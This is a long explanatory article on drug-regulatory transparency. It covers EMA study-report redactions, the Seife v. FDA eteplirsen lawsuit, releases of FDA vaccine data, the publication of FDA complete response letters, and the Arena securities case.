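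The EMA's review of redactions has one gap. Under the 2018 guidance, if a company submits no justification table for a document, the agency assumes the document contains no commercial redactions and doesn't check for any.

### Suspension and restart

Publication depended on the agency's staff and budget. In 2018, as the EMA prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, it suspended the policy to free staff for other work. During the pandemic it published data only on Covid-19 medicines. *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by an EMA official to drug companies, reports that in 2022 companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of 46 Covid-19 procedures, and the agency accepted some in three. The share of commercially redacted material was again 0.01%, even though these medicines were among the industry's most valuable products.

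The EMA restarted the policy for medicines with new active substances that received a committee opinion from September 2023 onward, and it published the first reports on these medicines in January 2024. At the restart, it was not asking companies for redacted reports on most medicines it had assessed in the previous five years. Researchers who want those reports have to request them under Policy 0043 and wait.

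The scope in force in 2026 dates from May 2025 and covers all new applications except those for generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and hybrids, which rely partly on another product's trials. It also covers new uses and major new versions of existing medicines. The EMA publishes the reports whether its committee favoured the medicine, rejected it or never reached an opinion because the company withdrew its application. Including failed applications matters because, as the reboxetine case showed, companies benefit most from withholding disappointing trials.

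The 2025 guidance also added a temporary kind of redaction. If a trial is still running and its participants don't know which treatment they are getting, the company may redact interim results that could reveal it. Once the trial ends, this reason for redacting them no longer applies.

### Humira and the agreed redactions

Drug companies resisted the new openness. In 2012 someone asked the EMA for three study reports on Humira, AbbVie's anti-inflammatory drug and one of the best-selling medicines of all time. In January 2013 the agency decided to release them. AbbVie sued, arguing that the reports were entirely confidential, and in April the president of the EU's General Court blocked the release until the court could rule.

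The EMA appealed, and in November the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the order. He held that AbbVie could temporarily block the release only of specific information that it could show would cause serious and irreparable damage if released. The company then stopped trying to withhold the reports in full and proposed individual redactions. The EMA accepted some and rejected others, AbbVie dropped its lawsuit, and the agency released the redacted reports in 2014. The General Court never ruled on whether the original decision was right.

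Emily O'Reilly, who had succeeded Diamandouros as European Ombudsman, suspected that the agency had conceded too much. She opened an inquiry in April 2014 without waiting for a complaint, obtained the unredacted reports and AbbVie's correspondence with the EMA, and sent the agency 75 questions. Her *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* describes many of the reasons for the redactions as "extremely general". The main reason was that the text was relevant to an ongoing development programme. Yet the documents dated from 2007 or earlier, so a programme that was current when AbbVie wrote them might have ended long before the redactions.

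The EMA replied that it only had to name the category of information each redaction protected, and that explaining every redaction in detail would waste resources and delay releases. O'Reilly wanted the agency to obtain enough evidence from AbbVie to know that the programme existed and was sensitive, because otherwise it would "permit a company to self-assess". She did not ask it to publish the details of AbbVie's plans. The justification table now requires companies to provide similar evidence.

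By the time the EMA answered O'Reilly's questions, it had already released most of the hidden text to a researcher who had asked for the same reports. The restored passages included test results, the reasoning behind the number of patients, and changes to the protocol and the statistics. O'Reilly thought these looked important to doctors and researchers. The case shows that the agency had agreed to hide parts of the scientific record that it was willing to release soon afterwards. O'Reilly didn't identify a hidden danger in the restored text, so the case is not evidence that the redactions misled anyone about Humira's safety.

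At the end of her inquiry, the European Ombudsman, O'Reilly, announced that she still considered four redactions unjustified. The EMA defended some of the remaining redactions by saying that AbbVie was developing new doses and that lot numbers could reveal where and when the company made the drug. Although O'Reilly had the full text, all she could do was suggest that the agency reconsider if it received another request. AbbVie, by contrast, had been able to delay the release for more than a year by suing.

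### The Court of Justice rulings of 2020

Two other companies took the question left open by the Humira settlement to the Court of Justice. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop the EMA from releasing a study report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The agency had offered to redact certain details in both cases, but the companies argued that it should have presumed the entire documents confidential.

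Gerard Hogan, the advocate general in both cases, agreed with the companies in September 2019. An advocate general advises the court before it decides, but the judges are free to disagree. Hogan argued that a study report has value as a whole, even if no single page contains a secret. EU law bars rivals for several years from relying on another company's trial data in their own European applications, but it can't stop them from using a published report to win approval in a country with weaker protection.

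The argument for a presumption of secrecy deserves more weight than the bare assertions that the EMA rejects. Rivals do take an interest in these documents. Doshi and Jefferson note that most of the two million pages the agency had released on request went to industry. A page-by-page test may also miss harm that comes from releasing a report as a whole. But a presumption of secrecy would have again required researchers to prove the importance of documents they had never seen, as Gøtzsche and Jørgensen had to at first.

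The court ruled against PTC and MSD in January 2020. It held that an agency may presume that a class of documents is confidential but need not, and can examine each document instead. A company that objects must then explain which data are sensitive and how their release would harm it. It may argue that a rival will misuse the data abroad, but a general fear of misuse is not enough. Neither company had identified specific passages and shown how releasing each one would cause harm.

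The rulings established that the EMA could lawfully release reports after examining them, but did not make release automatic. The court did not adopt O'Reilly's broader view that "Public health should always trump commercial interests". Companies can still sue. If one asks the court for an urgent order over a redaction that the EMA has rejected, the agency publishes the report with the disputed text hidden and replaces that version after the court decides.

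### When privacy removes the evidence of harm

The 0.01% figure leaves out privacy redactions, which can remove far more of a report. These redactions matter most in the patient narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to each person who died or suffered a serious or otherwise notable adverse event. A narrative typically records when the patient took the drug, when the symptoms began, whether they stopped after treatment ended, and whether the investigator thought the drug caused them. A table can show that three patients had strokes, but a reader needs the narratives to judge whether the drug is a plausible cause.

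For *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients*, Hodkinson, Heneghan and colleagues (2021) obtained study reports for 35 trials of two Johnson & Johnson antipsychotics, with 12,316 participants in total. Twenty-nine of the reports had the narratives removed from the appendix. Three more had heavier cuts, with pages missing from the main report or some results blacked out. The other three had only light redactions, such as patient numbers and investigators' names, that most people would expect privacy to require.

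Johnson & Johnson supplied nearly all the reports through the YODA project, a Yale University scheme that gives researchers access to company trial data. Only two came from the EMA's website, so the agency was not responsible for most of these cuts. The researchers couldn't get reports on seven further paliperidone trials from the EMA because of a court case over public access to trial data in 2019 and 2020. The review therefore shows what privacy redaction can do to a study report, but not how often the EMA allows it.

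The loss mattered because summary tables can miss harms like the one alleged for risperidone. Johnson & Johnson had faced more than 13,500 lawsuits claiming that it failed to disclose that the drug could cause breast growth in boys. Of the 35 reports, 22 listed an adverse event only if more than 5% of patients in some treatment group had it, and the other 13 used a threshold of 2%. An uncommon side effect that did not count as serious could fall below the threshold and might then appear only in the individual records.

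The researchers recovered some of the narratives missing from the redacted reports by using data on individual patients, which YODA also gave them for 34 of the trials. These narratives attributed the drug-related deaths to suicide, heart disease and stroke. They also described three mild to moderate cases of breast growth, all in adults and probably due to the treatment. Only three of the trials involved children or adolescents, so the narratives provide little evidence about the boys in the lawsuits.

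Even so, the reports were far more complete than the journal articles, recording 650 serious adverse events against 82, though the estimated risks did not differ significantly between the two sources. Without the narratives, readers could still see how many events occurred but could not judge individual cases.

The EMA suggests ways to protect patients without deleting their narratives. A company can, for example, replace an age of 56 with a range of 50 to 60, and shift all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, so that the time between the first dose and the first symptom stays the same. The agency also recommends keeping the chance of identifying any patient to 0.09 or less. That chance is roughly 1 divided by the number of people in the data who share the same visible traits, so each patient should look like about 11 others. This is hard to achieve in a trial of a rare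 disease, which may have only a few dozen participants, and applying the limit strictly can leave very little of a narrative.

The EMA's current position is that companies should anonymise narratives rather than delete them. A company that redacts one in full has to explain why it could not anonymise it and how the loss affects the report's usefulness. But the EMA reviews these explanations less strictly than claims of commercial harm. It comments on the company's anonymisation and expects a reply to every comment, but it does not formally approve the result, and the company remains responsible for ensuring that nobody can identify a patient. Companies risk more by revealing too much, which may bring a complaint from a patient or a data protection authority, than by hiding too much, which risks only further questions from the EMA. Anyone who consults a published study report about harms should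 therefore first read the anonymisation report, which should say whether the company has cut any narratives in full.

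## Eteplirsen: a journalist's lawsuit over redacted FDA trial data

When the FDA approves a drug, it posts its own reviewers' assessments online with some redactions. It doesn't routinely post the company's clinical study reports, although the EMA now does for new medicines. Anyone who wants them from the FDA has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which since 1967 has given the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies.

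*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (Morten and Kapczynski, 2021) describes how requests for company data held by the FDA work. Companies mark material as confidential when they submit it. When someone requests that material, the FDA tells the company, which proposes redactions. The agency is supposed to check these proposals but doesn't always. Requesters have to describe the records they want without having seen them, and they often wait months or years. In the 2018 fiscal year, the FDA denied 449 requests for faster handling and granted none.

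Morten and Kapczynski are both lawyers affiliated with the Yale programmes that helped Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, sue the FDA over its redactions, so they are not neutral observers. His case concerned eteplirsen, which Sarepta Therapeutics sells as Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that affects boys and young men. The main facts come from two court rulings and were not in dispute.

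### An approval against the reviewers' advice

Duchenne patients lack dystrophin, a protein that strengthens muscle fibres, because of mutations in the gene for it. Eteplirsen makes cells skip one section of the gene so that they can produce a shorter but working protein. This could help the roughly 13% of patients who have a suitable mutation.

Sarepta's case for approval relied on two trials with the same twelve patients. Study 201 compared the drug with a placebo for 28 weeks. In Study 202, the longer follow-up, everyone took the drug. Sarepta measured how far patients could walk in six minutes and how much dystrophin their muscle biopsies contained. The dystrophin measurement was a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result used in place of direct evidence that patients benefit. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint if the disease is serious and the drug offers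 an advantage over existing treatments.

Reviewers from five FDA offices unanimously recommended against approving eteplirsen because of deficiencies in the trials, according to *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. If the agency had followed their advice, it would have sent Sarepta a complete response letter explaining why it was not approving the drug. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. An office director among the reviewers appealed to the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, who sided with Woodcock on 16 September 2016. The agency, which had received thousands of calls and emails urging approval, approved the drug three days later.

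Seife made his request that December. The FDA refused to speed it up, and he sued in May 2017. The agency then agreed to faster handling, and he narrowed his request. The dispute arose from the main text of the two study reports, certain tables and graphs, and the protocols and statistical plans, with any changes to them.

### What Sarepta and the FDA withheld

Sarepta proposed the redactions and gave its reasons. The FDA removed a few and accepted the rest, relying on Sarepta's statement that release would harm it competitively. By December 2017 Seife had about 45,000 pages, although the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2020) also gives a figure of over 35,000. He challenged only some of the redactions in the two study reports and their appendices. They covered four kinds of information:

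- trial procedures, including dosing methods and the timing of certain tests
- results, including tables that analysed measurements of individual patients
- exploratory endpoints, some of which Sarepta might pursue in later research
- adverse events classed as unrelated.

In March 2019 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ordered Sarepta to check whether any of the hidden text was already public. Some of it was, and Seife received new copies with those passages restored. Furman later described the original redactions as "riddled with errors". Many of the redactions the EMA rejected had also hidden text that was already public. The check shows that Sarepta and the FDA had been careless, but it restored only public text, so it gives little indication of how important the remaining hidden text was.

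### From substantial harm to customary secrecy

The FDA relied on Exemption 4, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Since 1974, many courts had used a test from the *National Parks* case to decide what counted as confidential. Information qualified if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would cause "substantial harm" to the supplier's competitive position. According to Morten and Kapczynski, this test was narrow enough that some determined requesters obtained trial data, though the data were incomplete.

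The Supreme Court abandoned the substantial competitive harm test while Seife's case was pending, in a case brought by a newspaper publisher, Argus Leader Media. The publisher had asked the Department of Agriculture for food-stamp sales at individual shops, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*. It won in the trial court and the department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association did, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020).

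In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the grocers. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. The test now depends mainly on how the owner treats the information, rather than on what would happen if it were released. A company that keeps all its trial data secret can therefore pass the test easily. In a partial dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer warned of a common temptation "to regard as secret all information that need not be disclosed".

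Congress had already added a separate requirement in 2016 because it thought agencies were using the exemptions too freely. For requests made after 30 June 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not discuss this requirement because the publisher's request was older. The requirement did apply to Seife's request, and his case was the first in which a federal appeals court decided what it meant for Exemption 4.

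### Why Seife lost

Furman ruled for the FDA and Sarepta in October 2020, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision on 5 August 2022. By then Seife accepted that the redacted text fell within Exemption 4, but he argued that the FDA had not shown the harm that the 2016 law requires.

The Second Circuit held that an agency withholding information under Exemption 4 must show that release would foreseeably harm the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied it, and must explain that harm in "reasonably specific detail". The FDA and Sarepta had argued that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. The court rejected this because releasing a confidential document always destroys its confidentiality, so the 2016 requirement to show harm would add nothing. It also rejected Seife's view that an agency must show a measurable loss in the information's economic value.

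That was a partial victory for people who request documents. Perez (2022), in *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning*, reported that companies would now have to justify claims of commercial harm. But the harm can be small, as the law firm Crowell & Moring stressed in *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of “Competitive Harm”* (2022).

Sarepta's main witness was Ian Estepan, its chief of staff and head of corporate affairs. He explained how rivals could copy or adapt the design of the trials, use Sarepta's data as a comparison group for their own drugs, and work out which endpoints it might pursue next. Sarepta had spent more than three years developing its procedures, including how to measure dystrophin, and at least three other companies were working on similar drugs. This account of harm was more specific than the general references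 to "ongoing" development that the EMA had accepted for Humira.

Seife's best witness was Peter Lurie, a former senior FDA official. Lurie thought rivals were "unlikely" to find some of the data attractive and were "presumably" designing different drugs. He also conceded that the trial results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The judges concluded that he was disputing only how much harm release would do, and under their test any foreseeable commercial harm was enough to justify withholding the data. They also criticised his hedging, which was hard to avoid because he could not read the redacted passages.

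Seife also argued that similar information was already public. Furman had ruled that the public information must be identical to the redacted text, and the Second Circuit faulted Seife for not showing which information was public when he made his request.

Furman declined to read the redacted text. He relied on an index of the redactions and on sworn statements, which he presumed were made in good faith. The only people who had compared the redacted text with the reasons for redacting it worked for the company or for the agency whose decision Seife was investigating. In the slimming-drug case, by contrast, the European Ombudsman's staff had inspected the files.

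Neither court weighed the public's interest in the data. Furman accepted that the data would inform doctors and patients and help outsiders assess the FDA's actions, but the law has no exception for public health. Furman wrote that Seife should ask Congress if he wanted one. The EMA, by contrast, normally refuses to treat protocols or side effects as commercial secrets.

### What stayed open about the drug

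The main weakness of the evidence was public despite the redactions. Anyone could learn that only twelve patients took part and that the FDA's reviewers found the trials deficient.

The redacted details might still have helped outsiders with narrower questions. Without the timing of tests and the tables of individual measurements, a reader cannot fully check whether changes in dystrophin matched changes in walking, or whether one or two patients account for an average. The exploratory endpoints might have supported the main results or undermined them. Calling an adverse event unrelated to treatment is a judgment, and a reader needs the details of the event to question it. The hidden text may have been reassuring on all these points, but it never came out, so we can't tell from Seife's case whether the redactions concealed anything that would have changed a doctor's mind.

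The EMA refused to authorise eteplirsen and published an assessment report in September 2018. Morten and Kapczynski write that by mid-2020, nearly four years after the FDA's approval, Sarepta had produced no persuasive evidence that the drug worked, citing a 2019 report by the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US body that assesses the value of treatments. Sarepta was charging close to $1 million per patient per year and expected sales of more than $400 million in 2020. The lack of persuasive evidence suggests that the reviewers' doubts were reasonable, though it doesn't show that eteplirsen is useless.

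### A pilot with one volunteer

Meanwhile, in January 2018, the FDA had begun a pilot to publish study reports for newly approved drugs without waiting for requests. Woodcock, who had overruled the eteplirsen reviewers, explained its aims. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases First Clinical Study Report For Approved Janssen Drug* (2018), the agency would publish parts of the reports on the main trials behind each approval, after removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. It would not publish data on individual patients, and companies could decline to take part.

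Janssen, the drug division of Johnson & Johnson, agreed to the publication of a clinical study report on its prostate cancer drug Erleada. Citeline's *Erleada Clinical Study Report Is First Release In Drug Review Transparency Pilot* reported that the release ran to 1,062 pages on one trial. It included the body of the report, the protocol and the statistical plan. Cochrane's *An Open Letter in Response to the FDA’s Public Comment Request* noted that this was much more than a journal article would contain, but that only one of a possible nine companies had taken part.

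The FDA ended the pilot on 26 March 2020, according to *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports* (Brennan, 2020). By then the agency was more interested in improving its own review documents. These can explain a decision more clearly than a company's report, but an outsider who doubts the FDA's reading of a trial needs the evidence its reviewers had.

Johnson & Johnson already shared trial data through Yale's YODA project, so its decision to volunteer was unsurprising. A company with a trial as contentious as Sarepta's had little reason to join. A voluntary scheme is therefore least likely to produce the reports that outsiders most want to check.

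### The Pfizer vaccine file

Requesters have a stronger claim to data on vaccines. FDA rules for biological products make safety and efficacy data available once the agency licenses the product, except in extraordinary circumstances. In September 2021, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency sued the FDA for the data behind Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The main dispute was over how quickly the agency had to release the data.

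The FDA offered to release 500 pages a month, and at that pace it would need until 2076, according to Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021). The estimated size of the file later rose to 450,000 pages, which would have taken 75 years at that pace. The agency had to check each page for material it could withhold, so even a file with few redactions could take decades to release.

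In January 2022, Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the FDA's schedule. His order in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) required the agency to release more than 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 every 30 days, though it could still redact exempt passages. A revised schedule in February set monthly targets of up to 80,000 pages before returning to 55,000.

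The FDA reported in December 2023 that it had finished. In July 2024 it disclosed that it had found but not released another file of just over a million pages on the vaccine's emergency authorisation. Pittman ordered the agency to release that file by 30 June 2025. When it asked for an indefinite delay, he refused and accused it of trying to hide the file's existence. His January 2025 order, again titled *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2025), sets out this history. The group had received hundreds of thousands of pages before it learned that the largest file was missing. A public list of the agency's documents, like the one Doshi and Jefferson had wanted from the EMA, could have revealed the gap sooner.

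Pittman's orders show that the FDA could work far faster than it had claimed, but people with less famous requests may have waited longer as a result. The responsible FDA office had about ten staff when the case began. It hired fourteen more, but said each would need two years to train fully. A second lawsuit by the same group added more vaccine records. The Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* summarises a July 2025 ruling in which another judge accepted that the two lawsuits had placed an extraordinary workload on the agency. Together they covered about 5.7 million pages, and since July 2023 the FDA had been releasing between 90,000 and 180,000 pages a month.

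### Could the FDA disclose more?

Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA could avoid many of these disputes by publishing trial data itself, and that it needs no new law to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The FDA's own regulations, however, forbid it to release confidential commercial information. Furman relied on those regulations when he ruled that the law prohibited disclosure of eteplirsen's trial procedures, a point the Second Circuit did not need to decide. If Morten and Kapczynski are right, the FDA could remove that obstacle by changing those regulations.

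Two statutes might still prevent disclosure. The first, in the main US drug law, protects trade secrets about a "method or process", which Morten and Kapczynski take to mean manufacturing. The second, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets unless the law authorises them to. Morten and Kapczynski argue that most trial data are not trade secrets, and that a properly made FDA regulation would authorise disclosure anyway. The FDA has often read both statutes as more restrictive, and earlier proposals for modest disclosure drew threats of legal challenges, so a new rule would probably be challenged in court.

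Under the plan, access would depend on how sensitive a document is. Companies would lightly redact their study reports, and the FDA would check the redactions and publish the reports. More sensitive material, above all data on individual patients, would go only to researchers who explained why they wanted it and whose requests the FDA had vetted. They would have to sign an agreement not to identify patients, share the data or use it commercially. The agreement could also require them to finish promptly and publish their findings. The FDA cannot impose such conditions when it releases documents in response to ordinary information requests.

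Similar schemes already exist. Between 2014 and 2018, Johnson & Johnson shared data from more than 200 trials through YODA, and Morten and Kapczynski found no evidence that competitors had misused the data. Known cases of misuse are rare, though anyone who broke an agreement would have good reason to hide it.

They also point to the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Later independent research found signs of the danger in data that the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Outside researchers with access to the data might have recognised the signs earlier, though doctors might not have listened.

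PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, says disclosure would weaken the incentive to develop drugs. It argues, roughly, that trials are expensive and that rivals who could read the results would save money on their own research or use the data to win approval abroad. It also argues that the government would owe companies compensation for taking their property.

Morten and Kapczynski answer that companies will keep producing the data because they must run trials to sell drugs. US law already stops generic drug makers from relying on the original company's data for a period, and vetted researchers would have to promise not to use the data commercially. They also cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling under which a company can claim compensation only if the government promised secrecy. The FDA could therefore stop making that promise for future applications, but disclosing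 older files is legally riskier.

The legal reply is stronger than the economic one. Companies will keep running trials for the drugs they pursue, but they might pursue fewer drugs if each trial became less valuable. Morten and Kapczynski note that no study has conclusively shown that secrecy provides a significant incentive, so the size of the effect is unknown and may be small for most drugs. Eteplirsen is one of the harder cases. Morten and Kapczynski accept that novel trial designs and new ways of measuring a drug's effects can deserve protection, and Sarepta could plausibly claim to have spent years on both. Vetted access would suit such a trial better than publication or secrecy, because an independent specialist could check the dystrophin measurements without revealing the method to a rival.

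Morten (2026), in *The Second Patent Bargain*, suggests a different way to give drug companies an incentive to disclose. Companies can apply for extra time on a patent, and Morten proposes that the public should demand fuller information in return.

Vetted access would help Seife less. Morten and Kapczynski would give health researchers priority, and YODA bars users from passing data to others and requires them to publish their findings in peer-reviewed journals. A journalist who signed such an agreement could not print the passages the FDA had redacted, even if they showed that its reviewers had been right about eteplirsen.

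## FDA rejection letters: what companies told investors

If the FDA had followed its reviewers' advice on eteplirsen, Sarepta would have received a complete response letter, and the public would probably not have seen it. Laurent's *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026) explains that the FDA has sent these letters since August 2008 and that its regulations require it to describe every specific deficiency it found and, when possible, recommend a remedy.

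Until 2025 the FDA generally published a rejection letter only after it had approved the drug. Until approval, or indefinitely if the drug was never approved, investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's own account, usually a press release. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a medicine, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

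The black boxes in a redacted study report show readers where text was removed. When a company announces an FDA rejection in a press release, it writes a new text and chooses what to include, so readers can't see where anything is missing.

### What the press releases left out

FDA staff could measure what companies left out because they had the letters. Peter Lurie, who later testified for Seife, led the team behind *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the *BMJ*. The team studied all 61 applications that received a first complete response letter from the FDA's drug centre between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013, using only that first letter for each. It counted letters about two different uses of the same drug separately, according to *The Rheumatologist*.

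The researchers split each letter and press release into statements and sorted them into seven domains, including safety and efficacy. They checked which of the FDA's statements had a match in the company's release. For example, if the FDA asked for a new trial and criticised a factory, its letter would contain at least two statements, and a release that mentioned only the factory would match one of them.

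| What the FDA wrote | Number in the letters | Number matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

The average letter contained about eleven statements, of which the company repeated one or two. Companies issued no press release after 11 of the 61 letters, and after another 13 they issued releases that repeated none of the letter's statements. In those 24 cases, nobody could have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a press release.

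These percentages need careful reading because a press release doesn't have to reproduce a whole letter, many of the missing statements may have been minor, and a company might have told investors more on a conference call. But the omissions in the row on deaths are hard to excuse, because a higher death rate among treated patients is about the most important thing a regulator can report about a drug. Six of the seven companies left it out of their announcements.

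The researchers worked for the FDA, which had its own view of how companies described the letters. An earlier FDA task force had argued for publishing them partly because companies might give an incomplete picture of the agency's reasoning, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025). In 2025 the FDA cited the study as evidence that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons and that they had avoided mentioning 85% of its safety and efficacy concerns. That figure is the share of concerns the companies omitted, not the share of companies that omitted them or the share of company statements that were false.

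FDA staff later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency declines to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these refusals. Companies disclosed only 16 of them, and only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA had given. Most of the reasons were scientific rather than administrative.

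Lurie saw three possible remedies, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. Companies could publish their letters, they could write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, though it would probably have to change its regulations first. Ten years later, the FDA published letters without changing its regulations.

### The FDA starts publishing the letters

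On 10 July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 rejection letters for applications submitted between 2020 and 2024, all for drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) that most of the letters were already on the FDA's website, in the files for each drug. The release therefore disclosed little new information, though it made the letters easier to find.

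The next batch, on 4 September, was more important because it contained 89 previously unpublished letters, dating from 2024 onward, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. They included the rejections of Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA therapy and of drugs from Regeneron and Stealth BioTherapeutics, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. The FDA promised to release future letters "promptly after they are issued", naming the companies but removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

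The redactions mostly cover manufacturing. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) describes extensive cuts to information about production processes and product quality, and lighter cuts to clinical and statistical criticism. The EMA makes a similar distinction. This probably serves doctors and patients better than the reverse would, but investors may care just as much about a factory problem, since it can delay a drug as long as a failed trial.

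Two letters from July 2026 show how much the value of publication depends on what the FDA redacts. Ascelia Pharma had announced that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation for its liver imaging drug, Orviglance. In the published letter, the FDA raised a more specific concern. After one set of radiologists failed to find the drug superior, Ascelia had three new readers assess the images, and the FDA thought that knowledge of the earlier results might have biased the new readers' training. Days after the letter appeared, Ascelia issued a fuller account and disputed the criticism, saying that the new readers had no prior knowledge of the images or results. For Galderma's rival to Botox, PharmaVoice compared the documents and found that the company's announcement contained more information than the published letter, in which the FDA had redacted most details of the factory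 problems.

PharmaVoice also reported that earlier letters showed discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics told investors about the rejection of its Cushing's syndrome drug and what the FDA had written. As long as the FDA keeps publishing the letters, outsiders can compare them with what individual companies told investors, which only Lurie's team could do before.

### Objections and pauses in 2026

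Companies objected that the FDA had changed its position without following the usual procedure. For years the agency had treated letters about unapproved drugs as exempt from disclosure under both the Freedom of Information Act and its own regulations. Dickos and Butler noted in *CRL Release Update* (April 2026) that the agency had reversed that position without a formal notice or a request for public comment, though no company had yet sued.

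On 20 April an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to warn companies before publishing their rejection letters and give them 10 days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed Pharma Files Citizen Petition Targeting FDA’s Trove of Rejection Letters*. The company's lawyers argued that publication broke federal confidentiality law and could cause "competitive harm", as Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters* reported. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, has argued that publishing the letters may hinder discussions between the FDA and companies, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*.

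The request for notice is reasonable, since the EMA lets companies propose redactions and still publishes their reports. But the FDA might accept the proposals too readily, as it did when Sarepta marked up its trial reports. It should check companies' proposals for these letters especially closely, because the letters are about the companies' own failures.

The FDA stopped posting new letters in April. A government spokesperson confirmed the "temporary" pause in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. On 10 July the agency posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. The most recent concerned a cancer treatment whose rejection the company Hengrui announced that same day, and the oldest dated from 23 April. By 13 August the FDA's database contained 458 records, according to Laurent.

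Meanwhile the government planned a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis, and BioCentury expected the agency to propose it in October (*FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures*, 2026). On 12 November Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have halted the disclosures. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started them, had left the agency by then. A practice that depends on one commissioner's enthusiasm is easy to stop, so investors can't count on seeing future letters.

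### When an omission becomes a half-truth

US securities law gives investors some protection even when the letter stays secret. Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC rule against fraud, prohibits false statements about material facts and also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. For example, a company that truthfully announces "our trial met its main goal" may still have misled investors if it knew that more patients died on the drug than on placebo.

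The rule doesn't require a company to publish everything investors would like to know. Someone who sues must identify a statement, explain how the missing fact made it misleading, and show that the company acted with scienter, meaning intent to deceive or serious recklessness. Two appeals court rulings from 2016 show how these requirements apply to a company that keeps the FDA's doubts private.

### Arena and the rat study

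While Arena Pharmaceuticals was testing lorcaserin, a weight-loss drug, on thousands of people, it also ran a study in rats to see whether the drug could cause cancer. By February 2007 the rats were developing mammary, brain, skin and nerve sheath tumours. Arena reported this to the FDA that May. It suggested that lorcaserin raised prolactin, a hormone linked to cancer in rats, and that the tumours might therefore not be relevant to humans.

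The FDA let the human trials continue but asked for follow-up tests and updates every two months. It had some reasons to be reassured, including that the rats had absorbed nearly twice as much of the drug as expected, which widened the margin between their exposure and a patient's. The consent forms for the human trials also mentioned the rat findings, but Arena did not tell its investors about them.

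In March 2009 Arena's chief executive, Jack Lief, told investors that the company was confident of approval. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Schueneman v. Arena Pharm., Inc.* (2016), he based that confidence partly on "all the animal studies that have been completed". An SEC filing in May cited animal studies as evidence of long-term safety, and another executive said in September that Arena had favourable results on everything it had compiled so far.

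The FDA disclosed the rat study on 14 September 2010, in briefing documents for a meeting of its outside advisers. Arena's shares fell 40% in a day. The advisers voted 9–5 against approval, but a panel of pathologists later found that Arena had overreported the tumours, and the FDA approved the drug in June 2012, according to Courthouse News.

A trial judge dismissed the investors' lawsuit because she saw only a good-faith scientific dispute between Arena and the FDA. The Ninth Circuit reversed in October 2016. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit* (2016) explains that once Arena had cited its animal studies as evidence of safety, it had to disclose the one that linked the drug to cancer. Arena's view of the rat study might have been right, but investors would have wanted to know that the FDA was not yet convinced. The ruling let the case proceed but did not find Arena liable.

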